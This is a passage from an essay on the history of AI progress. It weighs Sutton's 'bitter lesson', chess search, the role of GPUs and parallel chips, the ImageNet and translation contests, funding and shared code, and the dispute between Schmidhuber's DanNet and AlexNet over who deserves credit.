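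Language models don't fit Sutton's argument neatly, because they learn from text that people wrote. Rogers (2026) points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but somebody has to write each text. Rogers also compares choosing training examples to suit a benchmark with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

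Sutton partly agrees. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Recent gains from reinforcement learning fit that expectation, although the models that made them were first trained on human text.

### Symbolic programs on faster machines

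Sutton's first example is chess, where the winning program was largely symbolic. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves, judged positions by criteria that people had supplied, and relied only a little on learning. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had expected brute-force search to produce a weak player at best.

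Shannon had reason to think so. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking three moves ahead for each player means considering 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. A standard shortcut skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. At best, looking ahead one more move by either player then takes about 6 times as much work instead of 35 times, and a computer 1,000 times faster can look almost four such moves further ahead.

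Logic solvers also gained from faster machines, as the time leap challenge showed, but they branch too often to run well on GPUs. In the mid-2000s, smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power, and Saphra and colleagues describe how manufacturers turned to parallel designs to keep improving their chips. The cost of parallel arithmetic then fell much faster than the cost of step-by-step search. Hooker's argument is strongest here because this shift favoured neural networks over symbolic search.

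Some symbolic programs now work alongside neural networks. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, used a neural network to propose steps in Lean's language and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Because the network proposes steps and the checker rejects the wrong ones, neither approach has simply replaced the other in mathematics.

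### Contests, money and shared code

AlexNet's 2012 result changed a whole field partly because of chips, but also because the ImageNet contest let everyone compare methods. Every team had the same pictures and the same measure of error, so sceptics could not blame AlexNet's 11-point lead on an easier test. According to Understanding AI, Li started the contest to attract more interest in ImageNet after a 2009 conference gave it only a poster.

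A shared measure can also favour the dominant method. Saphra and colleagues cite a 2005 warning that BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, might favour systems that translate by looking up such sequences. Neural systems won on BLEU anyway, which makes their victory more convincing.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began long-term funding for a neural network programme led by Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio. The funding probably helped Hinton's group in Toronto survive, but it was not necessary for success with GPUs, since Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won its 2011 contests outside the programme.

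Free software helped spread both n-gram models and neural networks. Large companies dominated machine translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware won the 2013 contest. Saphra and colleagues credit much of that win to KenLM, a free program that made very large n-gram models practical on ordinary machines. The Toronto team's published code did something similar for neural networks.

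Google bought the Toronto team's company after the contest, so the purchase cannot explain the win, but it gave students and other companies a reason to follow the team's approach. Nvidia was worth less than $10 billion in 2012 and more than $3 trillion in 2024. Clark (2019), discussing Max Welling's reply to Sutton, worried that people who can run very large experiments would develop different expectations about computing from those who cannot. If he is right, money affects which ideas researchers believe in as well as which ones they can test.

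### Three heroes and a rival claim

Understanding AI credits the boom to "three visionaries who pursued unorthodox ideas": Hinton, Huang and Li. But by its own account, Huang was not thinking specifically about AI when he backed CUDA, and Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet. Only Hinton was trying to make neural networks succeed. In a comment under the article, a reader argues that the sceptics had been right to doubt each part, because the parts worked only in combination.

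The story also leaves out Krizhevsky, the paid workers who checked the pictures, and the groups that trained networks on graphics cards before Toronto did. Schmidhuber objects most strongly to the last omission. He says that DanNet, the network his colleague Dan Cireşan built, "triggered" the revolution in 2011, and that the "similar" AlexNet only joined it later. He adds that AlexNet's designers used ReLUs and dropout without citing the original work, and that neither was needed to win contests.

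The contest dates support Schmidhuber's claim to have won first, but they do not show that DanNet set off the wider change. Hsu reports that leading computer vision researchers took up neural networks only after AlexNet. DanNet's wins also show that a network could succeed on narrow tasks without ReLUs or dropout. AlexNet had to learn a thousand categories, and the Toronto team found that it overfitted badly without dropout.

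People's memories are good evidence of what they believed and wanted, particularly when records from the time agree. Li recalls losing confidence in ImageNet after the second contest, which is plausible given the published scores. The only evidence that Nvidia refused Hinton a free card is his own account, though it is consistent with the weak demand for CUDA at the time.

Participants' memories are weak evidence of causes. Li can say what she hoped ImageNet would do, but she cannot know what would have happened without it. Agreement between accounts adds little if they draw on the same people, and Understanding AI relies heavily on Li's memoir and on journalists who had spoken to the participants. Schmidhuber also has a stake in the story, but anyone can check his contest results and papers, so his evidence about who came first is stronger than his opinion about what resulted from it.
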